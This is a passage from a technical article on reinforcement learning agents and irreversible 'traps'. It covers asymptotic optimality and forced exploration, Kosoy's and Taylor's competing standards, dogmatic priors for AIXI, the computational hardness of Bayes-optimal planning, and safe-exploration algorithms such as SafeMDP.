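3. Suppose that some situation, which a program could recognise from the history, recurs forever, but the agent takes a certain action in it only $n$ times. Another computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the agent takes that action for the $(n+1)$th time, and then gives maximal reward forever.
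4. The agent never takes the action again, so it has the same experiences in both environments and its value does not approach 1 in either. In the second environment, it could have a value of 1 by taking the action whenever the situation recurs. The gap therefore never closes, which contradicts premise 1. So the agent must take the action infinitely often.
5. The same holds for any computable plan of several steps. The proof adds one step at a time, because the agent is certain of the maximal reward only when a single step of the plan remains.
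6. Suppose that carrying out one such plan in a recurring situation destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The chance of surviving $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is about 1 in 22,000.

The theorem covers any event $E$, not only destruction. $E$ is "accessible infinitely often" if there are a computable plan, a recognisable situation that recurs forever, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, whenever the situation occurs, following the plan for $k$ steps causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, $E$ "becomes inaccessible". If the No Heaven assumption holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability 1, $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible. The result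 is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, because the situation must recur in a positive share of all steps.

The No Heaven assumption is not very restrictive, since it allows maximal rewards infinitely often as long as they do not fill most of the agent's horizon. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even when the assumption fails, so the conclusion applies to them regardless.

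The word "incapacitated" in the paper's title is more open to dispute. It refers to an agent for which destruction has become inaccessible. The paper accepts that this would be an odd description of a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself, but argues that a person or an autopilot could lose those means only by losing a great deal of ordinary ability. This is plausible when destruction by any means has become inaccessible, because an agent that can still dismantle a guard rail can still fall. It is less plausible for a single danger. If engineers fill in a pit, falling into it becomes inaccessible and the agent is no worse off. The theorem doesn't distinguish this from locking the agent in a cell.

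The theorem also applies only to dangers that stay within reach. It does not cover the two-button world, where the agent chooses once and never gets another chance at the other result. Unlike that example, the theorem shows that an agent may survive any number of encounters with a danger and still be almost certain to succumb to it later.

Premise 1 is the one to give up. It requires the agent to do well even in a world where the thousandth jump from a roof leads to paradise, however improbable the agent considers that world. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. Most people would say he chose correctly, although his choice rules out asymptotic optimality. Given their result, Cohen and colleagues also consider it reasonable that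 AIXI stops exploring. They propose leaving exploration to a mentor instead, which later sections discuss.

### Patience instead of elapsed time

Asymptotic optimality keeps the discount factor fixed and takes the limit as time goes to infinity, so it ignores almost all of the discounted reward the agent was supposed to collect. With a discount factor of 0.999, rewards after step one million carry only about $10^{-434}$ of the total weight, measured from the start. An agent could earn nothing for a million steps, become optimal after that, and still satisfy the definition.

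Kosoy's criterion avoids this by counting regret from the first step and letting $\gamma$ approach 1, which makes the agent more patient rather than older. Suppose the best policy earns 1 per step. One agent earns nothing for its first 1,000 steps and then acts optimally. Another earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps, then falls into a trap and earns nothing from then on.

| Discount factor | Regret of the slow learner | Regret of the trapped agent |
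|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 0.99999 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

As the agents become more patient, the temporary loss disappears and the permanent loss approaches the maximum. By contrast, both agents are asymptotically optimal in time, because neither can do better from its position after step 1,000.

This change also removes the pressure to explore forever. Step 4 of the curiosity argument depends on counting a gap in full no matter how late it occurs. Under Kosoy's criterion, a very late gap adds almost nothing to the regret of an agent with a given discount factor, so that agent can stop exploring after a limited time. A more patient agent may need to explore for longer, but the share of total reward it loses by exploring can still shrink to zero as its patience grows.

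The change does not make the class of all computable environments learnable. In the two-button world, every policy has a normalised regret of at least 1/2 in one of the two environments, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. But an agent cannot meet Kosoy's criterion by ruining itself, and some agents can meet it on a suitably restricted class of environments.

### The password game

Excluding traps makes the standard achievable for many classes, but learning may still be extremely slow. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* demonstrates this with a game in which the agent must guess a password of $n$ binary digits. Each state is the string the agent has typed so far. After the last digit, a wrong password sends the agent back to the empty string, while the right one takes it to a state with reward 1. In that state, one action keeps the agent there and the other restarts the game. Every other state has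 reward 0.

The game has no traps, because the agent can always finish a wrong password and start again. It can get from any state to any other in at most $2n-1$ steps. But a wrong guess rules out only that password. If all $2^n$ passwords are equally likely, the agent needs about $2^{n-1}$ guesses on average, of $n$ steps each.

| Digits in the password | Diameter | Average steps to find the password |
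|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | about 5,100 |
| 20 | 39 | about 10.5 million |
| 40 | 79 | about 22 trillion |

Kosoy uses the password game to rule out a natural conjecture about how fast an agent can learn. In bandit problems, regret grows with the square root of the amount of information the agent must learn. This suggests that communicating MDPs might have a regret bound that combines powers of $K$, the length in bits of the environment's shortest description, the diameter $D$, and the running time $T$, with the exponent of $T$ less than one. In the password game, $D$ is $2n-1$, and $K$ is at most about $n$ plus a constant because a description needs only the rules and the password.

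Now let $T = n2^{n-1}$, which is enough time to try half of the passwords. With probability at least about 1/2, the agent earns nothing in that time, while someone who knew the password would earn nearly $T$. The agent's average regret is therefore at least about $T/2$. The conjectured bound is a power of $n$ multiplied by a power of $T$ whose exponent is less than one. Since $T$ grows exponentially with $n$, this bound falls below $T/2$ once the password is long enough, so it cannot hold.

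Bounds that depend on the number of states still hold because the game has $2^n$ states, but that number also makes them very weak here. For any fixed password length, the agent eventually learns, and its regret per step goes to zero. That guarantee is of little use to an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 when the password has 40 digits. The agent can make about 115 guesses in the 4,603 steps that carry 99% of its discount weight, so its chance of finding the password in that time is about one in ten billion.

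## Choosing by expected value when mistakes are final

Even in the two-button world, an agent with a prior over the two environments has some policy with the highest expected reward. One response to traps is therefore to drop guarantees for each environment and require only that the agent maximise expected reward over its prior. Jessica Taylor, who has also worked on agent foundations, argued for this in the comments on Kosoy's 2018 research agenda. She would keep both two-button environments in the hypothesis class. In her view, asymptotic optimality suits bounded optimisation problems but not steering a civilisation, which cannot start nuclear wars to test theories of deterrence. In a follow-up post, *Computational complexity of RL with traps*, Kosoy grants that traps are a problem for a definition of intelligence based on shrinking regret but not for Bayes-optimality.

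### A safe action and an irreversible button

Suppose an agent has a safe action that yields a reward of 0.8 each time the agent takes it. The agent can also press a button, after which it has no further choices. It assigns probability 0.7 to an environment in which the button yields a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and 0.3 to one in which the agent never receives any reward again.

The safe action is worth 0.8 per step, and pressing the button is worth 0.7. Waiting reveals nothing about the button, so the Bayes-optimal agent never presses it. The table shows the regret over 1,000 steps.

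| Policy | Button is good | Button is bad | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never press | 200 | 0 | 140 |
| Press at the first step | 0 | 800 | 240 |
| Press at the first step with probability 0.2, otherwise never | 160 | 160 | 160 |

If the button is good, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.2 at every step, so its regret grows without bound as $0.2T$. More patience does not change its choice, because not pressing yields 0.8 per step and pressing yields 0.7 in expectation, whatever the discount factor. If the agent could release the button, it would press once, see the reward and then choose correctly, losing only 0.24 in total on average.

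Lidayan, Dennis and Russell treat learning in an MDP as planning in a larger MDP that includes the agent's knowledge, and divide the value of a situation into the value of the information gathered and the prior value of the physical state. Pressing the irreversible button gives the agent complete information that it can no longer use, and lowers the value of its physical state from 0.8 to 0.7. If the agent can release the button, it keeps the 0.8 and gains information worth another 0.14 per step, since an agent that knew the truth would earn $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.94$ on average.

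An agent that never presses the button never learns to act optimally in the environment where the button is good. But no other available policy has a higher expected reward. The average regret of 140 is how much more reward the agent could expect if it knew whether the button was good. If it could find out by inspecting the wiring, doing so would be worthwhile as long as it took no more than 148 of the agent's 1,000 steps.

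A Bayes-optimal agent can still be incautious. If its credence in the good button were 0.9, it would press at the first step, and in one run in ten it would receive no reward from then on. The calculation counts ruin only as a loss of 0.8 per step. A designer who thinks ruin is worse than that has to make the rewards reflect it.

### When the two standards agree

For many classes of environments, Taylor's standard and Kosoy's lead to the same behaviour. *Proof section to an introduction to reinforcement learning* proves that if a countable class is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies learn it for any "non-dogmatic" prior, meaning one that gives every environment in the class some weight. If the regret of some family of policies vanishes in every environment as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average regret of the Bayes-optimal policies must vanish too. Dividing by the prior weights, as described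 earlier, then gives a guarantee for each environment.

Therefore, when a guarantee is available for each environment, an agent that maximises expected reward loses nothing in the limit. The dispute is about classes with traps, where such a guarantee is often unavailable.

Kosoy accepts that one could drop regret bounds there, but thinks it would be a mistake. One of her reasons is computational. The other is that she wants a theory to explain why intelligent agents do better than agents that run on instinct, and why evolution produced general intelligence in a rather restricted environment. She thinks both are easier to explain with guarantees for each environment than with good results on average.

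Taylor replied that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that do well in our world, so the good fit is no coincidence. An animal could run something like AIXI with a suitable simple prior, with no guarantee of doing well in other worlds. She later agreed that this doesn't explain why a simple prior that does well in our universe exists at all. An agent with unlimited computing power could start out knowing physics, if physics is simple enough, but she saw no similar argument for an agent with limited computing power. Kosoy suggests that part of the explanation may be that our environment is favourable, an idea the next section discusses.

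This exchange does not refute Taylor's proposal as a rule for choosing actions. Its weakness is that the agent needs a good prior before it has learned anything. Kosoy describes an agent with what she calls "Bayesian paranoia". It finds it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell, so it never lifts the arm and never finds out that nothing would have happened.

### Dogmatic priors

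Leike and Hutter (2015) had already proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that such paranoia can make AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$ for as long as $\pi$ yields more than some small amount of reward. For each $\pi$, they construct what they call a dogmatic prior that has this effect. Despite its name, this prior is non-dogmatic in the sense used above, because it gives positive weight to every computable environment. The earlier theorem does not rule it out, because the class of all computable environments is not learnable.

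The construction works as follows.

1. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$, such as 0.05. Let $\xi$ be AIXI's usual mixture of all computable environments.
2. Define a new environment $\nu$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ would do, $\nu$ gives observations and rewards with the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Because $\pi$ is computable, $\nu$ belongs to AIXI's hypothesis class.
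3. Form the new mixture $\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$. Every environment keeps some weight, so $\xi'$ still qualifies as a universal mixture. (The weights add up to less than one, which the formalism allows.)
4. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The agent's credence in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 95%.
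5. Continuing with $\pi$ is worth the same under $\nu$ as under $\xi$. Any other action earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1 \;<\; \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, any departure from $\pi$ has an expected value of at most about 0.048. The agent continues with $\pi$ if it expects more than 0.05 from it, and departs only when its prospects are already so poor that it has little to lose.

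In a bandit problem, such an agent can keep pulling an arm that gives a reward of 0.1 when the next arm gives 1. Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly. If a policy $\pi$ gets only every third digit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does the same, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. They show that for any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal prior with which AIXI's total discounted reward is within that margin of the policy's in every environment.

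AIXI learns from evidence here, but the evidence never corrects its false beliefs, because they concern only actions it does not take. Leike and Hutter point out that its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. In his thesis, Leike gives a second construction in which every environment has a twin that behaves identically under $\pi$ but punishes any departure from it, and the prior favours the twin. The agent can then learn a great deal about which environment it is in but never distinguish that environment from its twin.

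These priors are hard to rule out as contrived. Leike and Hutter call the reference machines behind them unnatural, and one could require that AIXI measure program length in a sensible programming language. A natural test is whether a short program can translate each of two languages into the other. Translating from the original language into the dogmatic one adds only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, which is five bits for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Translating in the other direction takes little more than a description of $\pi$, of $\varepsilon$ and of the original language. A language with a simple dogma therefore passes easily, and the test works only if we already have a sensible language to compare with. Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to single out natural machines failed because the distribution it looked for does not exist. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive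 Intelligence* still lists the dogmatic prior as a notable example of how AIXI can fail to converge to acting optimally.

The theorem does not show that maximising expected reward is the wrong rule. Given its beliefs, the dogmatic agent is as justified in obeying $\pi$ as the agent above is in leaving the button alone. To an outside observer, a 30% credence that an unknown button is harmful seems reasonable and a 95% credence that any unusual action leads to hell does not, but the definition of Bayes-optimality does not capture this difference. Taylor concedes that specifying the right prior directly seems hard, and hopes that learning theory will give some guidance about which prior to use.

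Leike and Hutter name one large exception, which is that the Bayes-optimal policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if all the hypotheses are ergodic MDPs and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. Such a hypothesis class excludes threats of permanent punishment.

Extra exploration would also correct a dogmatic belief, but the agent would try real dangers too, as the curiosity theorem showed. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp has to explore even when it considers the experiment very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

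Pareto optimality is a much weaker standard, but it does not help either. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history. The class contains a version of the two-button world that produces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, so it cannot dominate $\pi$.

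### Posterior sampling with and without traps

Kosoy's computational objection is that even with a good prior, an agent may be unable to work out what maximises expected reward. She considers an agent whose prior is an explicit list of MDPs, each with its own table of transitions and rewards. If none of them contains a trap, the agent can use posterior sampling (the Thompson sampling described above, in which it follows the best policy for a randomly drawn hypothesis). The running time is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the list and tables. The algorithm falls short of the Bayes-optimal normalised reward, but the difference vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

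*Entropic Regret I* uses a related problem to prove a regret bound for deterministic MDPs. Its central lemma concerns a contextual bandit, in which the agent faces a fixed sequence of situations that its choices cannot change. As in an ordinary bandit, a wrong guess has no lasting effect.

Posterior sampling can do very badly when there are traps. In the safe-action example, the agent draws the good-button hypothesis with probability 0.7 and presses. Otherwise it takes the safe action, learns nothing and later draws again. After five draws, the chance that it has not yet pressed is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. Even if its credence in the good button were only 0.05, it would eventually press, and its long-run expected reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.05 per step. Taylor made the same point with an agent that assigns a 5% probability to nuclear war being beneficial. With posterior sampling, it would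 have a 5% chance of starting a war on each draw, so after 14 draws it would more likely than not have started one.

### Why planning around traps is hard

When she wrote the follow-up post, Kosoy did not know whether some other efficient algorithm could come close to Bayes-optimality when there are traps. She asked on a theoretical computer science forum, and later added that an answer there had more or less settled the question. Achieving Bayes-optimality is NP-hard even if every hypothesis is deterministic, and so is getting within an error of order $1/N$ for $N$ hypotheses. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

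An example with a panel of $n$ switches shows where the difficulty comes from. The agent sets each switch once, in order. There are $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each with its own rule, such as "switch 1 up or switch 4 down". Under each hypothesis, the agent moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever as soon as it satisfies the rule. If it sets the last switch without satisfying the rule, it moves to a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Each hypothesis is a deterministic MDP with only $n+2$ states.

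Until the agent reaches the good state, it sees only which switch comes next, so its policy amounts to a list of settings. Its chance of success is the share of rules that the list satisfies. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy therefore means finding the settings that satisfy the most rules, which is an NP-hard problem known as maximum satisfiability. With 100 switches there are about $10^{30}$ possible lists. If a list satisfies every rule, its value is 1, ignoring the few steps spent on the switches. A list that breaks even one of the $N$ rules has a value of at most $1 - 1/N$. An algorithm that always came closer than $1/N$ to the best value would therefore find a list that satisfies every rule whenever one exists.

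Now suppose that a failed attempt returns the agent to the first switch. The agent can then satisfy one rule per attempt instead of finding a list that satisfies many rules at once, and it will reach the good state after at most $N$ attempts. With 20 switches and 10 rules, this takes at most 200 steps, a negligible loss for a patient agent. There are as many hypotheses as before, and they are almost the same, but the agent can now use trial and error instead of a hard calculation.

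*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the problem as intractable even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses with few states. "Small" here means polynomial, as is usual in complexity theory, rather than three or four. An agent with deterministic hypotheses only has to track the current state and which hypotheses its observations have not refuted. With $S$ states and $N$ hypotheses, there are at most $S \times 2^N$ combinations. Three hypotheses multiply the number of states by at most 8, which is manageable, but fifty can multiply it by about $10^{15}$.

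Chance makes planning harder still. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), part of the state is hidden. A Bayesian agent's problem is a special case in which the hidden part is which hypothesis is true. According to *POMDP*, a set of lecture slides from Tel Aviv University, finding the best strategy over a polynomial number of steps is NP-complete for deterministic POMDPs and PSPACE-complete for stochastic ones. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and its hardest problems are probably much harder than those in NP. An agent that knows its MDP completely can plan in polynomial time.

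These results concern the worst case, so the planning problems an agent actually meets may be easier, and an agent with unlimited computing power would not be affected. But the results remove the hope of a general method that is both efficient and nearly Bayes-optimal. An agent would need such a method to use Taylor's standard as a practical procedure and not only as a definition.

### How much of the best value can an efficient agent get?

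An efficient algorithm might still guarantee a fixed fraction of the best possible value. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes looking for such guarantees because, for many NP-hard problems, researchers know or have conjectured the largest fraction that any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve.

Suppose that each rule in the switch panel example mentions three different switches. An agent that sets every switch by coin flip breaks a given rule with probability 1/8, so it reaches the good state with probability 7/8 whichever hypothesis is true. A well-known result in complexity theory implies that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to satisfy a larger share of the rules than coin flips satisfy on average, even when some setting of the switches satisfies them all.

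A crude guarantee is also easy to get for an arbitrary list of $N$ equally likely hypotheses. The agent can find the hypothesis with the highest achievable value and follow the best policy for it, whichever hypothesis is true. Its expected value is then at least $1/N$ of the Bayes-optimal value, because the chosen hypothesis is true with probability $1/N$ and no policy can average more than the highest value achievable under any single hypothesis. With 20 hypotheses, this guarantees only 5% of the Bayes-optimal value.

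A share of the total reward can be misleading, however. If the bad state on the panel paid 0.9 instead of nothing, coin flips would earn almost 99% of the best value without having become any better at choosing settings. Kosoy therefore brings a fixed baseline policy $\pi_0$ into the comparison. With $V$ for expected reward over the prior and $\pi^*$ for the Bayes-optimal policy, a natural measure is

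$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)}{V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_0)},$$

the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that $\pi$ achieves. If $\pi_0$ always ends in the bad state, this remains 7/8 for the coin flips whatever the bad state pays.

Kosoy wants an algorithm with a guaranteed share of this kind, and a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better. The algorithm should also come close to the best possible regret when the environment has no traps. Whether this is achievable depends partly on whether a polynomial-time algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems could find the Bayes-optimal policy, a question she leaves open. If finding that policy is as hard as the hardest problems in PSPACE, she considers such tight results much less likely. She has also proposed getting around the hardness by having the agent learn about difficult computations by running programs, on the assumption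 that running them is harmless.

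## Assuming a forgiving world or a safe starting point

Although traps are hard to plan around, life on Earth has lasted for billions of years without falling into one that ended it. Inherited knowledge explains part of this. Children explore freely while their parents keep them away from dangers, which the parents learned about from earlier generations. (The next section covers such advisors.) Evolution supplied further knowledge through DNA. Kosoy points out that this explanation cannot be complete, because humanity as a whole, if counted as one agent, had no parent to warn it.

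### Human history as a series of episodes

In her 2018 agenda, Kosoy conjectured that humanity has avoided traps mainly by living in a favourable environment and in some sense knowing this. A single person or small group can rarely lead the whole species into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate to try the same unusual policy. Human history then roughly resembles episodic learning, with each life as an episode. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom has entered a trap, but only that person dies, and everyone who saw it learns to avoid the mushroom. Kosoy remarked that the conjecture is not encouraging about the risks from AI, though she later called that remark very speculative.

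A new life is a weaker reset than restarting a simulator, since each generation inherits whatever damage the last one did. That matters because learning algorithms depend heavily on resets. When Sharma and colleagues made resets rare in simulated robot tasks, the algorithms they tested often got stuck, including those designed to learn without resets. The conjecture therefore holds only if most damage stays small or heals.

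Taylor objected that people also avoid traps by thinking. Her examples were nuclear war and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Avoiding nuclear war takes continual thought, not trial and error. Nobody is born knowing how to deal with CFCs or could work it out alone in one lifetime. She argued that if lives were episodes of a learning algorithm, people would be born with the relevant knowledge. In her view, people have instead learned over history by summarising data, building models and passing them on.

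Kosoy replied that by "learning" she means only that the environment is unknown at the start. The algorithm can do any amount of reasoning, and teaching the next generation carries knowledge from one episode to the next. She also thought the CFC case proved little, because CFCs gave no small group an easy way to destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, governments acted only after some damage was apparent. She added that people already know enough from earlier experience to reject nuclear war without trying it.

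The reply about CFCs is convincing, since a mistake that people can see and correct in time is not a trap. The reply about nuclear war is a bigger concession. If knowledge from elsewhere has to prevent the first mistake, dividing history into lives is not enough to explain humanity's survival, and the theory also has to explain why that knowledge arrived in time.

Kosoy also cites evolution as evidence for a favourable world, since it never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life. Early experimenters with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions didn't destroy the world either, though they arguably knew too little physics to be sure they wouldn't. But if one of their experiments had, nobody would be left to ask the question, so our survival alone can't show whether the world is forgiving or we were lucky. Smaller disasters are better evidence because someone survives to observe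 them, but that evidence is less reassuring. Taylor pointed out that most species have gone extinct, and said she would not call it a success if 99% of people died and the rest rebuilt.

### Learning one layer at a time

Kosoy's answer to the timing problem is a sequence of learners $A_0, A_1, A_2, \ldots$, each more powerful than the one before. Her example runs from evolution to humanity as a whole, then to individuals and small groups, with advanced AI as a possible next member. The environment is favourable if it meets these conditions:

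1. An agent running $A_0$ falls into traps at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$ per step.
2. $A_0$ runs for $T_0$ steps, few enough that $\varepsilon_0 T_0$ is much less than 1. $A_1$ then takes over with everything $A_0$ observed, and falls into traps at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_1$.
3. The same holds for every later learner.

A chemist who mixes single drops finds out which mixtures explode before anyone builds a factory. The conditions allow for cases where running the factory first might have been disastrous. They require only that each learner is safe once it has the earlier observations. The learners may also be successive stages in a single agent's exploration.

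If $\varepsilon_0$ is one in a million and $A_0$ runs for 10,000 steps, the chance of a trap in the first layer is at most about 1%. The total can reach about 3% over three such layers and 63% over a hundred. A long sequence therefore needs the risk per layer to keep shrinking, which the conditions Kosoy sketched do not guarantee.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar arrangement, in which a slow outer process trains and constrains a faster inner one that may be misguided. The outer process acts through events such as death and bankruptcy, so it works only if the group can survive individual failures. Kosoy's conditions concern failures that would end the whole sequence, and no outer process can learn from those.

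Taylor considered the layered assumption an interesting research approach, but she did not expect our world to satisfy it, so an algorithm that is safe only in such worlds would be unsafe to run in ours. She also doubted that humanity could fully explore even its present layer. Kosoy replied that she wanted to know in which environments an agent can consistently learn how to deal with a trap before reaching it, and that she did not mean exhaustive exploration.

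### Effective reversibility

Taylor listed several features of the universe that help with this. Physical laws are the same at all places and times. An action's predictable effects are mostly local, and most fade away, for example into heat. Small systems often behave like large ones, so a city can serve as a model of a nation. If an agent has many copies, they can try different strategies, and the successful copies can take over the resources of those that fail.

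Kosoy observed that several of these features amount to a single condition: for the species as a whole, the environment is effectively reversible as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power. The second law of thermodynamics rules out literal reversal, so a burnt forest never returns to its exact former state, but a new one can grow. The condition therefore requires a reliable long-term source of usable energy, such as the sun. Kosoy suggests that it could also allow irreversible damage, provided that the damage stays local and there is plenty of space elsewhere.

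The second law of thermodynamics does not by itself create traps. The heat death of the universe may be inescapable once reached, but if no policy can avoid reaching it, no action loses long-run value by leading there.

Kosoy thinks optimisation power probably means how far a policy diverges from some baseline, perhaps together with how much computation it takes. The baseline might be what people usually do. Suppose usual behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of leading into a trap over a year, and a new policy makes no course of action for the year more than 100 times as likely as usual behaviour does. The new policy's chance of leading into a trap is then at most one in 10,000. The limit has to apply to whole courses of action, because a policy that only doubles the probability of each of 30 successive choices can make that sequence a billion times as likely. A long record of safe ordinary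 behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent that searches hard for unusual plans will be safe.

### Does favourability say more than learnability?

Kosoy herself raised the most serious doubt about assumptions of this kind, which is that requiring some baseline policy to avoid traps excludes very little. Any learnable class of environments meets the requirement automatically if the baseline is the algorithm that learns the class. The requirement becomes informative only if the baseline must also meet some further condition, such as requiring little computation.

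The idea that an agent learns about dangers before it faces them has a related problem, because it describes the agent's whole prior and not any particular world. In the two-button world, each environment is harmless on its own, and only the pair is unlearnable. Excluding such pairs by assumption may just mean assuming that the prior is learnable.

Kosoy also sketched an "optimistic" prior $\xi$ that gives less weight to environments in which the agent would do badly. If $\xi_0$ is an ordinary universal prior, then in simplified notation

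$$\xi(\nu) \;\propto\; \xi_0(\nu)\, e^{-\beta R(\nu)}.$$

Here $R(\nu)$ is the regret in environment $\nu$ of an agent that acts almost optimally for $\xi$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the optimism. Since $\xi$ appears on both sides, it has to be consistent with the behaviour it produces.

In the two-button world, let $\beta = 5$ and suppose the agent leans towards button A. Its regret is then about 0 in environment 1 and about 1 in environment 2. The formula gives environment 1 a weight of $1/(1+e^{-5})$, or about 99.3%, which justifies pressing A. By symmetry, an agent that leans towards B can become equally sure of environment 2, even though neither agent has any evidence about the buttons. Taylor called the proposal a hack because it has the agent expect the world to be forgiving in general, instead of in the specific ways that knowledge of physics would support.

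Another of Kosoy's suggestions is based on the observation that many natural quantities vary as analytic functions. Anyone who knows such a function exactly in one region can extrapolate it everywhere else. By contrast, a program with an "if" clause can behave one way in every tested case and differently in the next. If danger varied as regularly as an analytic function, an agent could learn about a cliff before reaching the edge.

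### Being able to get back

Work on safe exploration makes this kind of assumption about particular states instead of the world as a whole. The agent starts somewhere safe and goes further only when it can expect to return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this with a skier who avoids a valley that has no lift. Their agent has a prior over MDPs, a home state $s_0$ and an exploration policy $\pi_o$. At a random time $T$, someone recalls it. The policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

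$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \;\big|\; \pi_o \text{ until time } T, \text{ then } \pi_r\big) \;\ge\; \delta.$$

The probability covers both chance in the environment and uncertainty about which MDP is true. The same return policy must work for every hypothesis. For example, if one of two paths leads home and the other is fatal, a safe route exists in every possible world, but the agent does not know which path to take.

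Marking states or actions as safe or unsafe is not enough in this setting. Suppose a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing each time the robot crosses it, and $\delta$ is 0.95. The robot survives five crossings with probability 0.951 and six with probability 0.941, so the same crossing can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one.

Replacing the uncertain MDP with an average one also fails. Suppose the robot must return through a gate that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the average MDP, each attempt succeeds half the time, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home, but in reality it has a 50% chance of being stuck permanently.

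Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to compute. This condition still uses the average MDP, but subtracts a penalty for every action whose result is uncertain. At the gate, the penalty lowers the estimated chance of getting home from 1 to 0, although the true chance is 0.5. If the robot is 90% sure that the gate opens, the estimate is 0.8 and the true chance is 0.9. The estimate is never higher than the true chance, but it can be low enough that the method forbids exploration that is safe enough.

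This notion of safety differs from avoiding traps in Kosoy's sense, because going through a door that locks behind the robot counts as unsafe even if the rooms on both sides are equally good. But the robot can check whether an action is safe by this definition without knowing what rewards lie ahead.

### A rover on nine squares

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) treats a case in which sets of safe states are enough. The agent knows exactly where each action leads, and the only unknown is a safety score for each state, which must stay above a threshold. Crossing a safe state repeatedly therefore doesn't make it riskier. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, also assumes that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

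Suppose a rover explores the nine squares below. It needs a score of at least 1, and $L$ is 1 per square. At the start it knows only the map and that A is safe.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A: 2.3 | B: 2.2 | C: 2.1 |
| Centre | D: 1.4 | E: 1.5 | F: 1.6 |
| Bottom | G: 0.5 | H: 0.6 | I: 1.2 |

The rover can move both ways between squares that share a side, except that E is a hollow whose only exit leads to F. In each round, SafeMDP does the following:

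1. It certifies every square whose score must be at least 1, given the readings so far. A reading of 2.3 at A guarantees at least 1.3 at B and D, but only 0.3 two squares away.
2. It permits a certified square only if the rover can reach it in one step from the permitted squares and get back to them through certified squares.
3. Among the permitted squares where a good reading could certify something new, it picks the one it is most uncertain about. The rover goes there by the shortest safe path and takes a reading.

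| Square measured | Certified squares | Permitted squares |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, D | A, B, D |
| B | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, C, D |
| C | A to F | A to F |
| D, E and F | A to F | A to F |

The reading at B shows that E is safe to stand on, but the rover still may not enter E because the way out leads through F, which might be dangerous. The reading at C certifies F as safe, so E becomes permitted as well. The last three readings certify nothing new, and the rover stops.

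SafeMDP never visits square I, although it is safe, because the reading of 1.6 at F guarantees a score of only 0.6 at I. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP enters no unsafe state and explores every state that any algorithm could certify as safe under these assumptions, to a chosen accuracy, which excludes I. When readings are noisy, the algorithm uses the lower end of a confidence interval, which it computes by treating the scores as a random smooth function (a Gaussian process).

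The guarantee depends on the assumed smoothness. If an engineer set $L$ to 0.5 by mistake, the first reading at A would seem to guarantee a score of 1.3 at G, whose true score is 0.5. The rover could then drive into G by following the algorithm correctly.

Later work relaxes other assumptions. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) allows random transitions. It proves that after adding an action to the safe set, the agent still has a non-zero probability of returning to known states without leaving the enlarged set. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018), the safety of a state can change over time. The agent has to consider whether its way back will still be safe when it needs it. Otherwise, it may end up in a state with no safe action.

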